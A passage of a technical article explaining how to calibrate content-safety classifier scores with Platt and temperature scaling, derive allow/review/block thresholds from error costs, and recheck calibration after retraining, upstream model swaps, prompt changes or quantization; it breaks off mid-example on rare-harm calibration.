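# Calibrating classifier probabilities for safety decisions with temperature scaling and Platt scaling, and re-checking them after model updates

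## Scores, probabilities and what calibration means

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, and most classifiers attach a number to each answer. A classifier is calibrated if people can read that number as a probability, meaning that about 10% of the cases it scores at 10% turn out to be positive. The idea comes from weather forecasting. *Classifier Calibration*, a survey by Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021), reprints a table from 1920 that compares 123 forecasts with the weather that followed. Rain fell after 8 of the 15 forecasts between 40% and 49%, so those forecasts were slightly too low. In safety work, the same question of whether scores match outcomes arises wherever a system uses a score to decide what happens to a message or request without human review.

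A hypothetical messaging service runs a classifier over 100,000 messages a day, of which 500 are harmful, so the base rate (the share of harmful messages in the traffic) is 0.5%. The classifier gives each message a score. The service allows messages that score below 10%, sends those from 10% up to 90% to a human reviewer, and blocks those at 90% or above. These thresholds are round numbers chosen for illustration. The right ones depend on how much harm wrong blocks and missed threats do, and on how much reviewers' time costs.

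Real systems work much like this. OpenAI offers developers a moderation model that returns a score between 0 and 1 for each category of harm, and suggests using the scores for routing and human-review queues. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a low-compute classifier with two thresholds that passes cases scoring between them to a language model that needs more compute. *SIRF* (2026) describes a production content-risk system that takes traffic flagged by an earlier model, escalates the clearest bad cases, releases the clearest good ones and leaves the rest under the existing controls.

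Suppose a day's messages include 500 harmful ones, and the classifier scores 1,000 of the day's messages at around 20%. If the classifier is calibrated, reviewers who read those 1,000 messages will find about 200 harmful ones. If the true frequency at that score is 2%, they will find about 20. The other 480 harmful messages have different scores, and some of them may have gone through without review.

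### From raw output to probability

A neural network's last layer produces a number on an unbounded scale, called the logit. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts the logit to a number between 0 and 1. Its inverse, ln(p/(1 − p)), is the logarithm of the odds, so a probability written as log-odds is also called a logit. A probability of 50% has a logit of 0, while 10% and 90% have logits of −2.2 and +2.2. The base rate of 0.5% has a logit of −5.3. Adding 1 to a logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7, whatever the message's original logit.

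With more than two categories, networks use the softmax function, which raises e to the power of each category's logit and divides each result by their sum, so the outputs add up to 1. With exactly two categories, softmax gives the sigmoid of the difference between the two logits. A general-purpose language model can work as a safety classifier this way. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (Weng, Li and Martin, 2026) prompts models that read both images and text to begin their answer with U for unsafe or S for safe, then applies softmax to the logits of those two labels. If U has a logit of 1.0 and S has a logit of 3.2, the difference is −2.2 and the stated probability of harm is 10%.

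Neither function makes the result trustworthy. The sigmoid guarantees only that the number is between 0 and 1. Weng and colleagues tested seven models on two benchmarks and found that, for a typical prompt, the models' average confidence in their own answers exceeded their accuracy by 17.5 to 33.7 percentage points.

### The definition, and the population inside it

Write Y = 1 for a harmful message, Y = 0 for a harmless one, and p̂ for the probability the classifier states. The classifier is calibrated if, for every value p that it gives,

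P(Y = 1 | p̂ = p) = p.

Calibration has to hold at each score level separately. Checking it requires a large group of messages with similar scores, because a single message is either harmful or not and can't show whether the condition holds.

If the condition holds at every level, the average stated probability must equal the base rate. This is easy to check, since the 100,000 probabilities from one day should sum to about 500. Google tells developers that if 1% of emails are spam, a good model's predictions should average 1%, and that an average of 20% is a sign of bias. However, a correct average doesn't prove that the condition holds. A classifier that gave 1% to a random half of the messages and 0% to the other half would have the right average but be wrong at both levels.

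Much of the literature on neural networks uses a weaker condition. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) require that 80 of every 100 predictions made with 80% confidence be correct, whichever category the network predicted. Errors in different categories can then cancel out. Suppose a classifier gives 100 messages a 10% probability of being harmful, and none are, and gives another 100 a 90% probability, and 80 are. It is 90% confident in all 200 predictions and 180 are correct, so it meets the condition even though both stated probabilities are 10 points too high. A service with separate thresholds for review and for blocking needs the stricter condition.

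The probability in the formula also runs over some population of messages, and a change of population changes the answer. A classifier by itself is therefore neither calibrated nor miscalibrated; it is calibrated *on* something. The base rate alone can make a huge difference. The two benchmarks that Weng and colleagues used consist of about 40% unsafe examples, against 0.5% in the messaging service. Suppose a classifier is perfectly calibrated on a benchmark with 40.3% harmful messages, and suppose that the live messages resemble the benchmark's in every way except the proportions. By Bayes' rule the true odds of harm for every message then shrink by the same factor:

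(0.005/0.995) ÷ (0.403/0.597) ≈ 0.0074, or about 1/134.

Messages that the classifier gives a 90% probability of being harmful are harmful about 6% of the time, and those it gives 99% are harmful about 42% of the time. The service would block both. The classifier's logit is 4.9 too high for every message. This is called a level shift, because all the probabilities are off in the same direction.

Calibration can get worse on a new population even when the share of unsafe examples is similar. Weng and colleagues chose the best prompt and correction for each model on one benchmark. On unseen examples from that benchmark, the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency was 0.042. With the same prompts and corrections, the gap was 0.133 on the other benchmark, which had a similar share of unsafe examples. A correction fitted on one population can also make probabilities worse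 on another. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) fitted a temperature, a single number that divides all the logits, on synthetic questions. Applying that temperature to a public dataset of requests with four possible intents raised the log loss (a penalty for probability placed on the wrong answer) from 0.123 to 0.232.

### Calibration is not ranking

People often judge classifiers by how reliably they score harmful messages above harmless ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful message scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, which has little to do with calibration, as two artificial classifiers show.

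The first classifier gives each of the 500 harmful messages a score of 8% and every other message 4%. It ranks the messages perfectly, and a threshold of 6% would separate the two groups without error. But the service's review threshold is 10%, so it allows all 500 harmful messages. If the scores were 60% and 30% instead, the ranking would be the same, but all 100,000 messages would go to the reviewers.

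The second classifier gives every message 0.5%. It is calibrated, because exactly 0.5% of the messages are harmful, but useless, because it cannot distinguish harmful messages from harmless ones. Weng and colleagues used a similar classifier as a baseline, comparing a constant prediction of 40.3%, the unsafe share of their training examples, with the average of 15 differently worded prompts. The constant prediction had the smaller calibration error on both benchmarks, but an AUROC of 0.5 against 0.731. Low calibration error alone is therefore weak evidence that a classifier is good.

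Only the first of these failures can be repaired afterwards. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) notes that a monotonic rescaling, meaning one that never reverses the order of two scores, can correct a score that ranks well but is miscalibrated. A function that sends 8% to nearly 100% and 4% to nearly 0% fixes the first classifier. No rescaling can fix the second, because its score is constant and any function of a constant is also constant.

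Some operators do without probabilities. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) ties scores to the false-positive rate, the share of harmless inputs that a threshold flags, so that operators can use one score to block at a rate of 0.1%, alert at 1% and escalate at 10%. This is useful because the rate depends only on harmless traffic, which is plentiful and fairly stable, while attacks are rare and keep changing. But a reviewer can't tell from the false-positive rate alone how likely a flagged message is to be harmful. In the messaging service, a false-positive rate of 1% means 995 harmless messages are flagged a day. If the same threshold catches 400 of the 500 harmful messages, 29% of the flagged messages are harmful. On a quiet day with 50 harmful messages, of which it catches 40, the figure is 4%, although the false-positive rate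 is the same.

### Three sets of labelled data

Fitting and checking a calibration correction requires labelled messages that the classifier has not learned from. The standard arrangement uses three separate sets. The classifier learns from the training data. The operator fits the correction and chooses the thresholds on the development data, also called validation or calibration data, then measures the result on the test data, which are used for nothing else.

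Training data is unsuitable for the second job because a classifier's scores on examples it has already seen overstate how well it does on new ones. Guo and colleagues explain that once a neural network classifies nearly all of its training examples correctly, it can only reduce its training loss further by becoming more confident, so more training pushes its probabilities towards 0 and 1. In one of their runs, with a 110-layer image classifier, the error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the log loss on those images got worse, because the network's probabilities had become less reliable.

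Such scores make extreme confidence look justified. *Probability calibration*, a guide from the software library scikit-learn, warns that a correction fitted on them will return probabilities closer to 0 and 1 than it should. In the extreme case, where every harmful training message scores higher than every harmless one, the best-fitting S-shaped curve becomes a step, and every new message gets a probability of 0% or 100%.

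Guo and colleagues and *Calibration of Neural Networks* (2023) both allow an operator to fit the correction on the same development data used to tune the classifier's settings. Guo and colleagues assume that the training, development and test sets come from the same distribution, which is hard to meet when harms are rare. A random sample of 10,000 messages from the service contains only about 50 harmful ones to divide between development and test. Adding harmful messages from elsewhere gives the operator more examples to fit on, but it also raises the base rate. Unless the operator adjusts for that change, the correction will make the probabilities too high on live traffic.

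### The calibration map, and what counts as a model update

The fitted correction is a calibration map, a function that takes the classifier's score and returns a probability. The map is separate from the classifier, and fitting it doesn't change the classifier's weights (the numbers it learned in training). It is also usually tiny. Temperature scaling uses one number, and Platt scaling, which passes the score through a fitted logistic curve, uses two. Even Berlin's map, which covers the whole range of false-positive rates, fits in a file of under 200 kilobytes.

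Because the calibration map is separate from the classifier, the map and the thresholds stay the same when the classifier changes. A model update here means anything that changes the score a given message receives. One kind is retraining, which Berlin notes tends to change the scores and break downstream systems that rely on them. Another is a new version of an upstream model. Many guardrails are probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) found a probe whose false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12% when the underlying language model was replaced, even though AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of their 18 main comparisons.

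When a language model does the classifying, its scores also depend on the prompt. Weng and colleagues write that "the prompt is part of the predictor", and across 15 rewordings of the same instruction, the standard deviation of a single input's score averaged 0.16 to 0.30. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), one model judged another's responses under 12 prompts, and the share judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%.

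Operators often quantize a model, storing its weights in fewer bits to save memory, and it is easy to overlook that this can change the model's calibration. In *Bits or permutations?* (2026), the calibration error of a model with 0.6 billion parameters rose from 0.182 at 16 bits to 0.332 at 4 bits, while that of a model with 1.7 billion parameters rose only from 0.240 to 0.284. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found mostly small effects on average confidence, with larger drops for some pairs of model and dataset. Quantization may well be harmless, but operators can't assume so for a particular classifier.

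A provider can also make the change without the customer doing anything. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records that on 7 October the name "chat-latest" began to point to a different model. On 25 September OpenAI fixed a fault in how two of its models encoded images, and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations. In the documentation for its moderation model, OpenAI says that it will upgrade the model continuously and that policies built on the scores "may need recalibration over time".

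Suppose an update to the messaging service's classifier adds 1 to the logit of every message. The ranking and the messages do not change, but the old calibration map now assigns 23% to messages that used to get 10%, and just over 10% to messages that used to get 4%. As a result, every message that was between 4% and 10% the day before now goes to a reviewer.

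## What decision theory asks of a probability

The messaging service used round numbers, 10% and 90%, as its thresholds. An operator who can assign a number to the harm from each kind of mistake can calculate thresholds instead.

### Two thresholds from three costs

Let r be the loss from one human review, h the loss from letting a harmful message through, and w the loss from blocking a harmless one. The service has three options for a message that is harmful with probability p. Allowing it has an expected loss of p·h, and blocking it has an expected loss of (1 − p)·w. Sending it to a reviewer has a loss of r whether or not the message is harmful, assuming for now that reviewers always decide correctly.

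A review is cheaper than allowing the message if r < p·h, so the service should

review when p > r/h.

Blocking is cheaper than a review if (1 − p)·w < r, so the service should

block when p > 1 − r/w.

Suppose r = 2, h = 100 and w = 20, in any unit. The thresholds are then 0.02 for review and 0.90 for blocking. The blocking threshold is the same as before, but the review threshold is a fifth of what it was. The old rule would let through a message with a probability of 9%, for an expected loss of 9, when the loss from reviewing it would be 2. Doubling r, h and w would leave both thresholds unchanged, because they depend only on the ratios between the three values.

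As r, the loss from each review, rises, the two thresholds move towards each other, and they meet at a probability of 16.7% when r is 16.7. Above that value of r, the service should never review and should block every message whose probability exceeds w/(w + h), which is also 16.7%. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives this two-action rule for any pair of losses from the two kinds of error. The rule can mean treating a case as bad when it is probably fine, as when a bank refuses a large card payment that is most likely legitimate, which is Elkan's example.

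In 1970 C. K. Chow, working on pattern recognition, proposed Chow's reject rule, which determines when a classifier should give no answer. As Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) describe it in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, Chow assigned a loss of 1 to any wrong answer and a fixed loss to giving no answer. The best policy is to abstain whenever the best available answer has a higher expected loss than abstaining. For two categories and an abstention loss of c, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the rule as two thresholds, c and 1 − c. The formulas above give the same thresholds if h = w = 1 and r = c. Chow's band is symmetrical, for example from 20% to 80%, while the service's band runs from 2% to 90% because a missed harm is assigned five times the loss of a wrong block.

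The assumption that reviewers are right affects the blocking threshold much more than the review threshold. Suppose reviewers miss 10% of the harmful messages they read but never block a harmless one. The expected loss from a review is then 2 + 10p, because some harm still gets through. The review threshold rises only from 2% to 2.2%, but the blocking threshold falls from 90% to 60%, because a reviewer is more likely to let harm through when the message is more likely to be harmful.

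The formulas also assume that the operator can state all three costs in the same unit. Franc and colleagues note that this is difficult in some applications. An operator can put a price on reviewers' time but has no obvious way to price the harm done by a threatening message.

### What a wrong probability costs

Both formulas need the true frequency of harm, but the service has only the probability its classifier returns. A theorem in a survey by Gopalan and Hu (2025), *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, shows that if a classifier is calibrated, no rule that uses only the stated probability can do better than acting as if that probability were true. Suppose 1,000 messages all have a stated probability of 3%. A rule that uses only this number has to treat them alike, and calibration means that 30 of them are harmful. Allowing them all costs 3,000, reviewing them costs 2,000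 and blocking them costs 19,400, so reviewing is best, as the formulas predict for p = 0.03. Gopalan and Hu also prove the converse, that a classifier must be calibrated if trusting its stated probabilities is the best policy for every possible set of costs.

Even the best policy based on a stated probability can perform poorly. For the constant classifier that gives every message 0.5%, the best policy is to allow everything, which loses 50,000 a day. For a less obvious case, suppose 1,000 messages have a stated probability of 1.5%, and all 15 harmful ones are among the 100 sent from new accounts. The service allows all 1,000 and loses 1,500. Reviewing only the messages from new accounts would have reduced the loss to 200, but the score doesn't distinguish them from the rest. In *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) call this hidden variation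 among messages with the same score "grouping loss", and rescaling the score can't remove it.

Now suppose the classifier's logits are twice as extreme as they should be. A stated probability of 1% has a logit of −4.6, but the correct logit is −2.3, which is a probability of 9.1%. The service allows the message because 1% is below the review threshold. The expected loss from allowing it is 9.1, compared with 2 for reviewing it.

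| Stated probability | True probability | What the service does | What it should do | Extra expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1.0% | allow | allow | 0 |
| 1% | 9.1% | allow | review | 7.1 |
| 10% | 25% | review | review | 0 |
| 95% | 81% | block | review | 1.7 |
| 99% | 91% | block | block | 0 |

A wrong probability adds no loss unless it changes the action. The true probability for the message at 0.01% is about 100 times the stated one, but the service still handles it correctly. In the general formula from Perez-Lebel and colleagues, the extra loss from a wrong action is the distance between the true frequency and the correct threshold, multiplied by what is at stake. At the review threshold the stake is h = 100, so the message at 1% incurs an extra loss of 100 × (0.091 − 0.02) = 7.1. In this example, messages with a true probability between 2% and 12.5% wrongly escape review,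 because a stated 2% corresponds to a true probability of 12.5%.

A single measure of overall calibration is a loose guide to decision losses. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), is the average gap between stated probability and true frequency. For payoffs between 0 and 1, Gopalan and Hu show that trusting the probabilities loses at most twice the ECE. Their worst case is a classifier that gives every case 50% when the true rate is slightly higher. A decision threshold between 50% and the true rate then puts every case on the wrong side. In another of their examples, the scores are spread evenly and each is too high by the same small amount ε. Only the few cases near the threshold change sides, and the loss is at most about ε².

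The upper limit is of little use when harm is rare. The messaging service's costs go as high as 100, so an ECE of 0.005 allows a loss of up to 1 per message, or 100,000 a day. That is twice what the service would lose by turning off the classifier and allowing every message.

Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested how much this matters with 6 pretrained models and 14 hate-speech datasets. They measured how much recalibration improved decisions at 11 thresholds between 0.01 and 0.99. The ECE and three similar measures predicted the improvement very poorly. The formula for the extra loss, applied to each model's measured calibration curve, predicted it far better, with an r² of 0.88. An operator deciding whether to recalibrate should therefore look at the frequencies around the thresholds in use.

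### When only the order counts

Some operators don't have to choose a threshold. Suppose the service can't block messages automatically and its reviewers can read exactly 1,000 a day. It should sort the day's messages by score and send the top 1,000 to the reviewers. Doubling every logit leaves the order unchanged, so the reviewers read the same messages and catch the same harm. Franc and colleagues prove more generally that if a classifier has to decide a fixed share of cases alone, its score only needs to put cases in the order of their expected loss.

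However, ranking messages by expected loss doesn't always give the same order as ranking them by probability of harm. The orders match if the service can only allow or review, because the expected loss of skipping a review is then 100p. If the service can also block, the expected loss without a review is either 100p or 20(1 − p), whichever is smaller. This loss is highest when p is 16.7%. Messages at 10% and 50% both have an expected loss of 10, so they should have equal priority for review. Doubling the logits changes the first probability to 1.2% but leaves the second at 50%, so the first message drops far down the queue. Calibration therefore matters here even though the number of reviews is fixed. It also matters if some harms are worse than others, because the operator then has to multiply each probability by a different loss.

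A fixed review capacity may also be the wrong size. On a quiet day, the thousandth message may have a 0.1% chance of being harmful, in which case reviewing it costs 2 and prevents an expected loss of 0.1. A manager deciding whether to hire another reviewer needs to know the probability that the last message in the queue is harmful.

### Tuning the thresholds directly

A service that needs only two cut-offs can choose them without calibrating its probabilities, by trying every pair on the raw scores of its labelled messages and keeping the pair with the lowest total loss. If the classifier's logits were double their calibrated values, a search with enough labels would settle on about 0.04% and 98.8%. These cut-offs would give the same decisions as thresholds of 2% and 90% on perfectly calibrated probabilities. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that moving a single threshold removes all of the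 loss from miscalibration, as long as the true frequency never falls when the score rises.

Several arguments support this objection. Elkan recommends exactly this procedure for naive Bayes classifiers, which are simple models that tend to rank cases correctly but usually give probabilities that are too extreme. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has, and cites studies on real data in which thresholds chosen from measured error rates did better. The decision also doesn't require exact probabilities. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* notes that with thresholds of 20% and 80%, a case at 88% is treated the same as one at 96%. In *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, Husain and Saha (2026) have noticed people using the default threshold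 of 0.50 without checking that it suits the task, a mistake that tuning fixes.

There is also experimental support for tuning thresholds, though it is narrower than it looks. Sheng and Ling, in *Thresholding for Making Classifiers Cost-sensitive*, trained decision trees on 12 small datasets and compared tuned thresholds with the one from Elkan's formula, at cost ratios from 2:1 to 20:1. Tuning was clearly better on nine datasets and identical on one. But they applied the formula to the trees' own probability estimates without recalibrating them first. The experiment therefore shows that the formula does badly with bad probabilities, which its defenders would accept, but doesn't compare tuning with recalibration. Perez-Lebel and colleagues regard tuning and recalibration as equally demanding, because finding the right threshold requires estimating the true frequency at each score.

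The best reason to want probabilities is that costs can differ from case to case. In Elkan's card example, refusing a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs $20 in annoyance. Approving a payment of x dollars loses x if it is fraudulent and earns 2% of x if it is not. The bank should therefore refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud is above 15.5%, and a $1,000 payment if it is above 3.8%. No single tuned threshold is right for both payments. The bank could tune a separate threshold for every amount, but a list of the right thresholds for every possible cost is equivalent to a calibration map.

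Tuning still works fairly well if the costs change for every case at once. If the cost of a review doubles to 4, for example, the formulas immediately give new thresholds of 4% and 80%, but a team that has kept its scores and labels can rerun its search in seconds.

A change in the base rate is harder for a team that has only tuned cut-offs. Suppose harmful messages fall from 500 a day to 50 and nothing else changes. An operator with calibrated probabilities can divide all the odds by about ten and leave the thresholds where they are. This is the same base-rate correction as in the benchmark example, and Elkan proves it in general. The team with tuned cut-offs has to collect new labels, with only 50 harmful messages a day to find. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that where thresholds are uncertain and base rates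 vary, people should evaluate classifiers with measures that score the probabilities, such as log loss.

A score can mean the same thing to several teams without being a probability, so the common argument that calibration helps teams share a score is weaker than people think. One team may use a classifier to block messages, another to suspend accounts and a third to raise alerts, and it is convenient if the score means the same thing to all of them. Berlin gives the score a fixed meaning with false-positive rates, although an operator can't compare those directly with r/h.

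The case for calibration is stronger when a service combines classifiers. Suppose a text classifier and an image classifier send cases to the same reviewers. If 10% of the text scored at 10% is harmful, but only 1% of the images with that score are, a queue sorted by raw score will be full of harmless images. This can happen even if each classifier ranks its own cases perfectly, so the earlier conclusion that only the order matters when capacity is fixed may not hold when classifiers share a queue.

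Probabilities are also useful for planning. Sahoo, Zhao and colleagues, in *Reliable Decisions with Threshold Calibration*, observe that decision makers use them to predict the losses of different rules before putting any into practice. The sum of the calibrated probabilities in the review queue is the number of messages that reviewers should expect to be harmful, and the sum over the allowed messages is the number of harms that the service should expect to miss. The length of the queue is a count of scores between the thresholds, so it needs no calibration. If the logits are doubled, the forecast can be badly wrong. For 1,000 messages with a stated probability of 1%, the service would expect to miss 10 harms at a cost of 1,000, but would miss 91 at a cost of 9,100. It would also wrongly conclude that reviewing them, at a cost of 2,000, was not worthwhile.

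A team with one classifier, one set of losses for its errors and a steady supply of recent labels can tune its cut-offs and ignore probabilities without making worse decisions. Many teams are probably in that position. A team needs calibrated probabilities, or something equivalent, once losses differ between messages, base rates change faster than labels arrive or several classifiers share a queue. Both approaches require labels and a fresh check after a model update.

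The conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that the classifier's logits are doubled. If they were only 1.1 times too extreme, a stated 1% would mean 1.5%, and the service would be right to allow the message. The miscalibration starts to cost money when the factor reaches about 1.18, where a stated 1% means 2%. An operator needs labelled messages to find out whether a particular classifier is above or below that figure.

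## How Platt scaling and temperature scaling are fitted

If a classifier's logits are all twice as extreme as they should be, dividing every logit by 2 corrects its probabilities. Temperature scaling estimates this divisor from labelled messages. Platt scaling, the older method, estimates both a multiplier and an amount to add to every logit. To fit either one, an operator runs the finished classifier on the development data and finds the numbers that give the lowest log loss.

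### The logistic curve

Platt (1999) devised his method for support vector machines in *Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines and Comparisons to Regularized Likelihood Methods*. A support vector machine draws a boundary between two categories and scores each case by how far it lies from the boundary, with a plus sign on one side and a minus sign on the other. The score can be any number, so nobody can read it as a probability. Platt scaling turns a score s into a probability q:

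q = σ(a·s + b).

The slope a determines how quickly the probability rises with the score, and b shifts the log-odds of every case by the same amount. Platt wrote the curve as 1/(1 + exp(A·s + B)), so his A and B have the opposite signs to a and b, which matters when copying fitted values from one program to another.

For a neural network, the score to use is the logit. If the logits are already calibrated, setting a = 1 and b = 0 leaves them unchanged. If an operator uses probabilities as the scores instead, no values of a and b leave every calibrated probability unchanged. For example, a curve that keeps 1% and 90% the same changes a correct 50% to 30%.

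The computer chooses a and b to minimise the log loss over the development messages, where y is 1 for a harmful message and 0 for a harmless one:

L(a, b) = −Σ [y·ln q + (1 − y)·ln(1 − q)].

A harmful message adds 0.11 to the loss if its probability is 90%, 2.3 if it is 10% and 6.9 if it is 0.1%. Confident mistakes therefore dominate the total. At the minimum, the derivatives with respect to b and a are both zero:

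Σ (q − y) = 0 and Σ s·(q − y) = 0.

The first equation means that the fitted probabilities add up to the number of harmful messages in the development data, so fitting b makes the average probability equal the fraction of messages that are harmful. The second rules out an overall tendency for the probabilities to be too high at high scores and too low at low ones, or the reverse. The equations don't guarantee calibration at every score, which requires the true log-odds to be a linear function of the score.

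Platt expected the log-odds to be a straight-line function of the score because, in his data, the number of cases in each category seemed to fall off exponentially towards the other category's side. If harmful cases have a density proportional to e^(c·s) at score s, and harmless ones a density proportional to e^(−d·s), Bayes' rule gives log-odds of (c + d)·s plus a constant, so the probability follows a logistic curve. An earlier approach fitted a bell curve to each category. If the two bell curves have different widths, the log-odds follow a parabola, and beyond some point a higher score gets a lower probability.

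Another earlier method fixed the curve at 50% for a score of 0 and fitted only its slope. Platt objected that one parameter may not be enough to describe the true probabilities. The same objection applies to temperature scaling with two categories, which uses the same curve.

Fitting the curve to training scores is a particular problem with support vector machines, because training leaves many cases with a score of exactly 1 or −1, and new cases don't cluster there. One of Platt's solutions is to keep 30% of the labelled data out of training and fit the curve to that. A team with too little data for this can use cross-validation instead, splitting the data into three parts and scoring each part with a classifier trained on the other two. Every case then has a score from a classifier that wasn't trained on it, and the team can fit a and b to all these scores. The team usually then trains the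 classifier it will deploy on all the data. That classifier's scores may differ a little from those of the other three, so the team should still check the fitted curve on test data.

### Softened targets

When labels are few, every harmful message in the development data may score higher than every harmless one. The slope then grows without limit and turns the curve into a step, just as it can on training scores. This happens, for example, if 50 harmful messages all score 3 and 50 harmless ones all score −3. Platt's remedy is to replace the labels 1 and 0 in the loss with less extreme targets:

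(N₊ + 1)/(N₊ + 2) for a harmful message and 1/(N₋ + 2) for a harmless one,

where N₊ and N₋ are the numbers of harmful and harmless messages in the development data. The formulas come from Bayes' rule. Someone who starts out thinking every rate from 0 to 1 equally likely, and then sees 50 cases that are all harmful, should give the next one a probability of 51/52, or 98.1%. With targets of 98.1% and 1.9%, the best slope in the example is 1.31, and the two groups of messages get those probabilities exactly.

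The softening shrinks as the number of labels grows. The target for a harmful message is 85.7% with 5 harmful examples and 99.8% with 500. Suppose the service had only five harmful examples, all with the same high score, and no harmless message had that score. It would send messages with that score to a reviewer because 85.7% is below its blocking threshold of 90%, which seems right for so few examples. The softened targets hardly affect the average fitted probability, because they change the sum of the fitted probabilities by less than 1. For a sample of 10,000 messages with 50 harmful ones, the sum goes from 50 to 50.04.

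### The numerical repair

*A Note on Platt's Probabilistic Outputs for Support Vector Machines* (Lin, Lin and Weng, 2007) proved that Platt's loss is convex, so a search can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the global one. It also identified faults in Platt's published program, including a bug that made it use the last case's target for every case when calculating the total loss.

Another fault came from the way computers round numbers. If a·s + b is 64, the probability that the message is harmless is about 10⁻²⁸. A program that calculates this as 1 − q gets exactly 0, whose logarithm is minus infinity. Platt's program used −200 in place of the logarithm of 0, though the correct value here is −64. Lin and colleagues rearranged the formula so that the subtraction never happens. With u = a·s + b and a target t, the loss for one message is

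(1 − t)·u + ln(1 + e^(−u)) if u is 0 or more, and

−t·u + ln(1 + e^u) if u is negative.

The two lines are algebraically equal. Choosing between them by the sign of u keeps the exponent from being positive, so the exponential can't overflow.

Lin and colleagues also changed the search. It starts with a = 0 and b = ln((N₊ + 1)/(N₋ + 1)), which gives every message a probability close to the base rate. It then uses Newton's method, choosing each step from the slope and curvature of the loss, and halves any step that doesn't reduce the loss enough. They proved that this always reaches the minimum, and compared it with Platt's program, with the bug corrected, on 110 fitting problems from each of two datasets. On one dataset, the two programs reached the same loss. On the other, Platt's averaged 589 overflow errors and had a slightly higher final loss, 158.62 against 157.83.

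A careless parameter search can ruin the fit. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, Khan and Misri (2026) worked with Laya, a decision model, which returns one of a fixed set of answers with a probability and writes no free text. They grouped questions by type and number of options and fitted a separate Platt curve to each group. With a plain Newton search, the slope for one group reached 79,820, and the average calibration error across groups was 0.139, hardly better than the 0.143 before any correction. Limiting the size of each step reduced the error to 0.078. Their code used labels of 0 and 1 instead of Platt's softened targets, which are meant to prevent such extreme slopes.

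### One temperature for every logit

Guo and colleagues proposed temperature scaling for networks with any number of categories. It divides all the logits by the same positive number T before the softmax:

q = softmax(z/T).

A T of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. A T above 1 makes them more equal, and with K categories each approaches 1/K as T grows. A T below 1 raises the top probability.

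The operator fits T by minimising log loss on the development data. The derivation is simpler with β = 1/T. Write z_k for the logit of category k and z_y for the logit of the correct category. The loss for one case is ln Σ e^(β·z_k) − β·z_y, with the sum running over the categories. Its derivative with respect to β is Σ q_k·z_k − z_y. At the minimum these derivatives add up to zero over the whole development set, so

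mean of z_y = mean of Σ q_k·z_k.

The left side is the average logit that the network gave to the correct category. The right side is what that average would be if the categories occurred with the scaled probabilities. For an overconfident network, the right side is too large at T = 1, and raising T brings it down. Since the right side never rises as T increases, the search can't get stuck in a false minimum. Guo and colleagues report that the search takes about ten steps and a fraction of a second. They also derive temperature scaling by showing that, of all the probability assignments that satisfy the condition, it gives the one with the highest entropy, meaning that the probabilities are spread as evenly as the condition allows.

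For example, suppose a network that answers yes-or-no questions always gives its chosen answer a logit of 2 and the other answer 0. It states a confidence of 88.1%, but only 70% of its answers are right. The average logit of the correct answer is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 0 = 1.4. If the scaled confidence is q, the average logit expected under the scaled probabilities is 2q. Fitting the temperature makes the two averages equal, so q is 70%. The logit of 70% is 0.847, which gives T = 2/0.847 = 2.36. Scaling reduces the log loss per answer from 0.727 to 0.611. The original loss was higher than the 0.693 that the network would have scored by stating 50% every time.

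The same T would reduce a predicted probability of 99% to 87.5%. That figure rests only on the assumption that one divisor works for every logit, because the network never predicted 99% on these development data.

Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2023), in *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks*, instead choose T so that the average confidence on the development data equals the share of correct answers. In the example this also gives 2.36. On eight combinations of image classifier and dataset, their temperatures were close to those from log loss (for example, 1.55 against 1.59 and 2.28 against 2.14), and the calibration errors differed by at most half a percentage point. Their rule does clearly better on some artificial problems they constructed, but on real data the choice between the two methods seems to matter little.

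Dividing by a positive number never changes which logit is largest, so temperature scaling never changes the network's answer. With two categories, it doesn't change the order of the cases either, because σ(s/T) always rises with s. With three or more categories, it can change the order of cases ranked by their top probability. Suppose one message gets probabilities of 52%, 24% and 24%, and another gets 50%, 49% and 1%. At T = 2, the top probabilities become 42% and 47%, so the second message now ranks higher. An operator who sorts cases by top probability may therefore get a different review queue.

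Operators who logged only the probabilities can raise each one to the power 1/T and divide by the sum of the results, which has the same effect as dividing the logits by T. Rounding can distort the fit, though. Khan and Misri had probabilities rounded to four decimal places, and 99% of the questions with eleven or more options had at least one option at exactly 0. Zero has no logarithm, so they had to replace it with a small number. Using 10⁻⁹ gave a temperature of 4.20, while using 0.00005 gave 2.25. They recommend logging the logits.

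### When harm is rare

With two categories, softmax(z/T) equals σ(s/T), where s is the difference between the two logits. This is Platt scaling with a = 1/T and b = 0. A probability of 50% stays at 50% whatever T is, and the others either all move towards 50% or all move away from it. Temperature scaling therefore can't lower every probability at once, although classifiers of rare harms often need this correction.

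Suppose the service's development data contain 900 messages with a logit of −2, of which 3% are harmful, and 100 messages with a logit of +2, of which 60% are harmful. The classifier's probabilities for the two groups, about 12% and 88%, are both too high.

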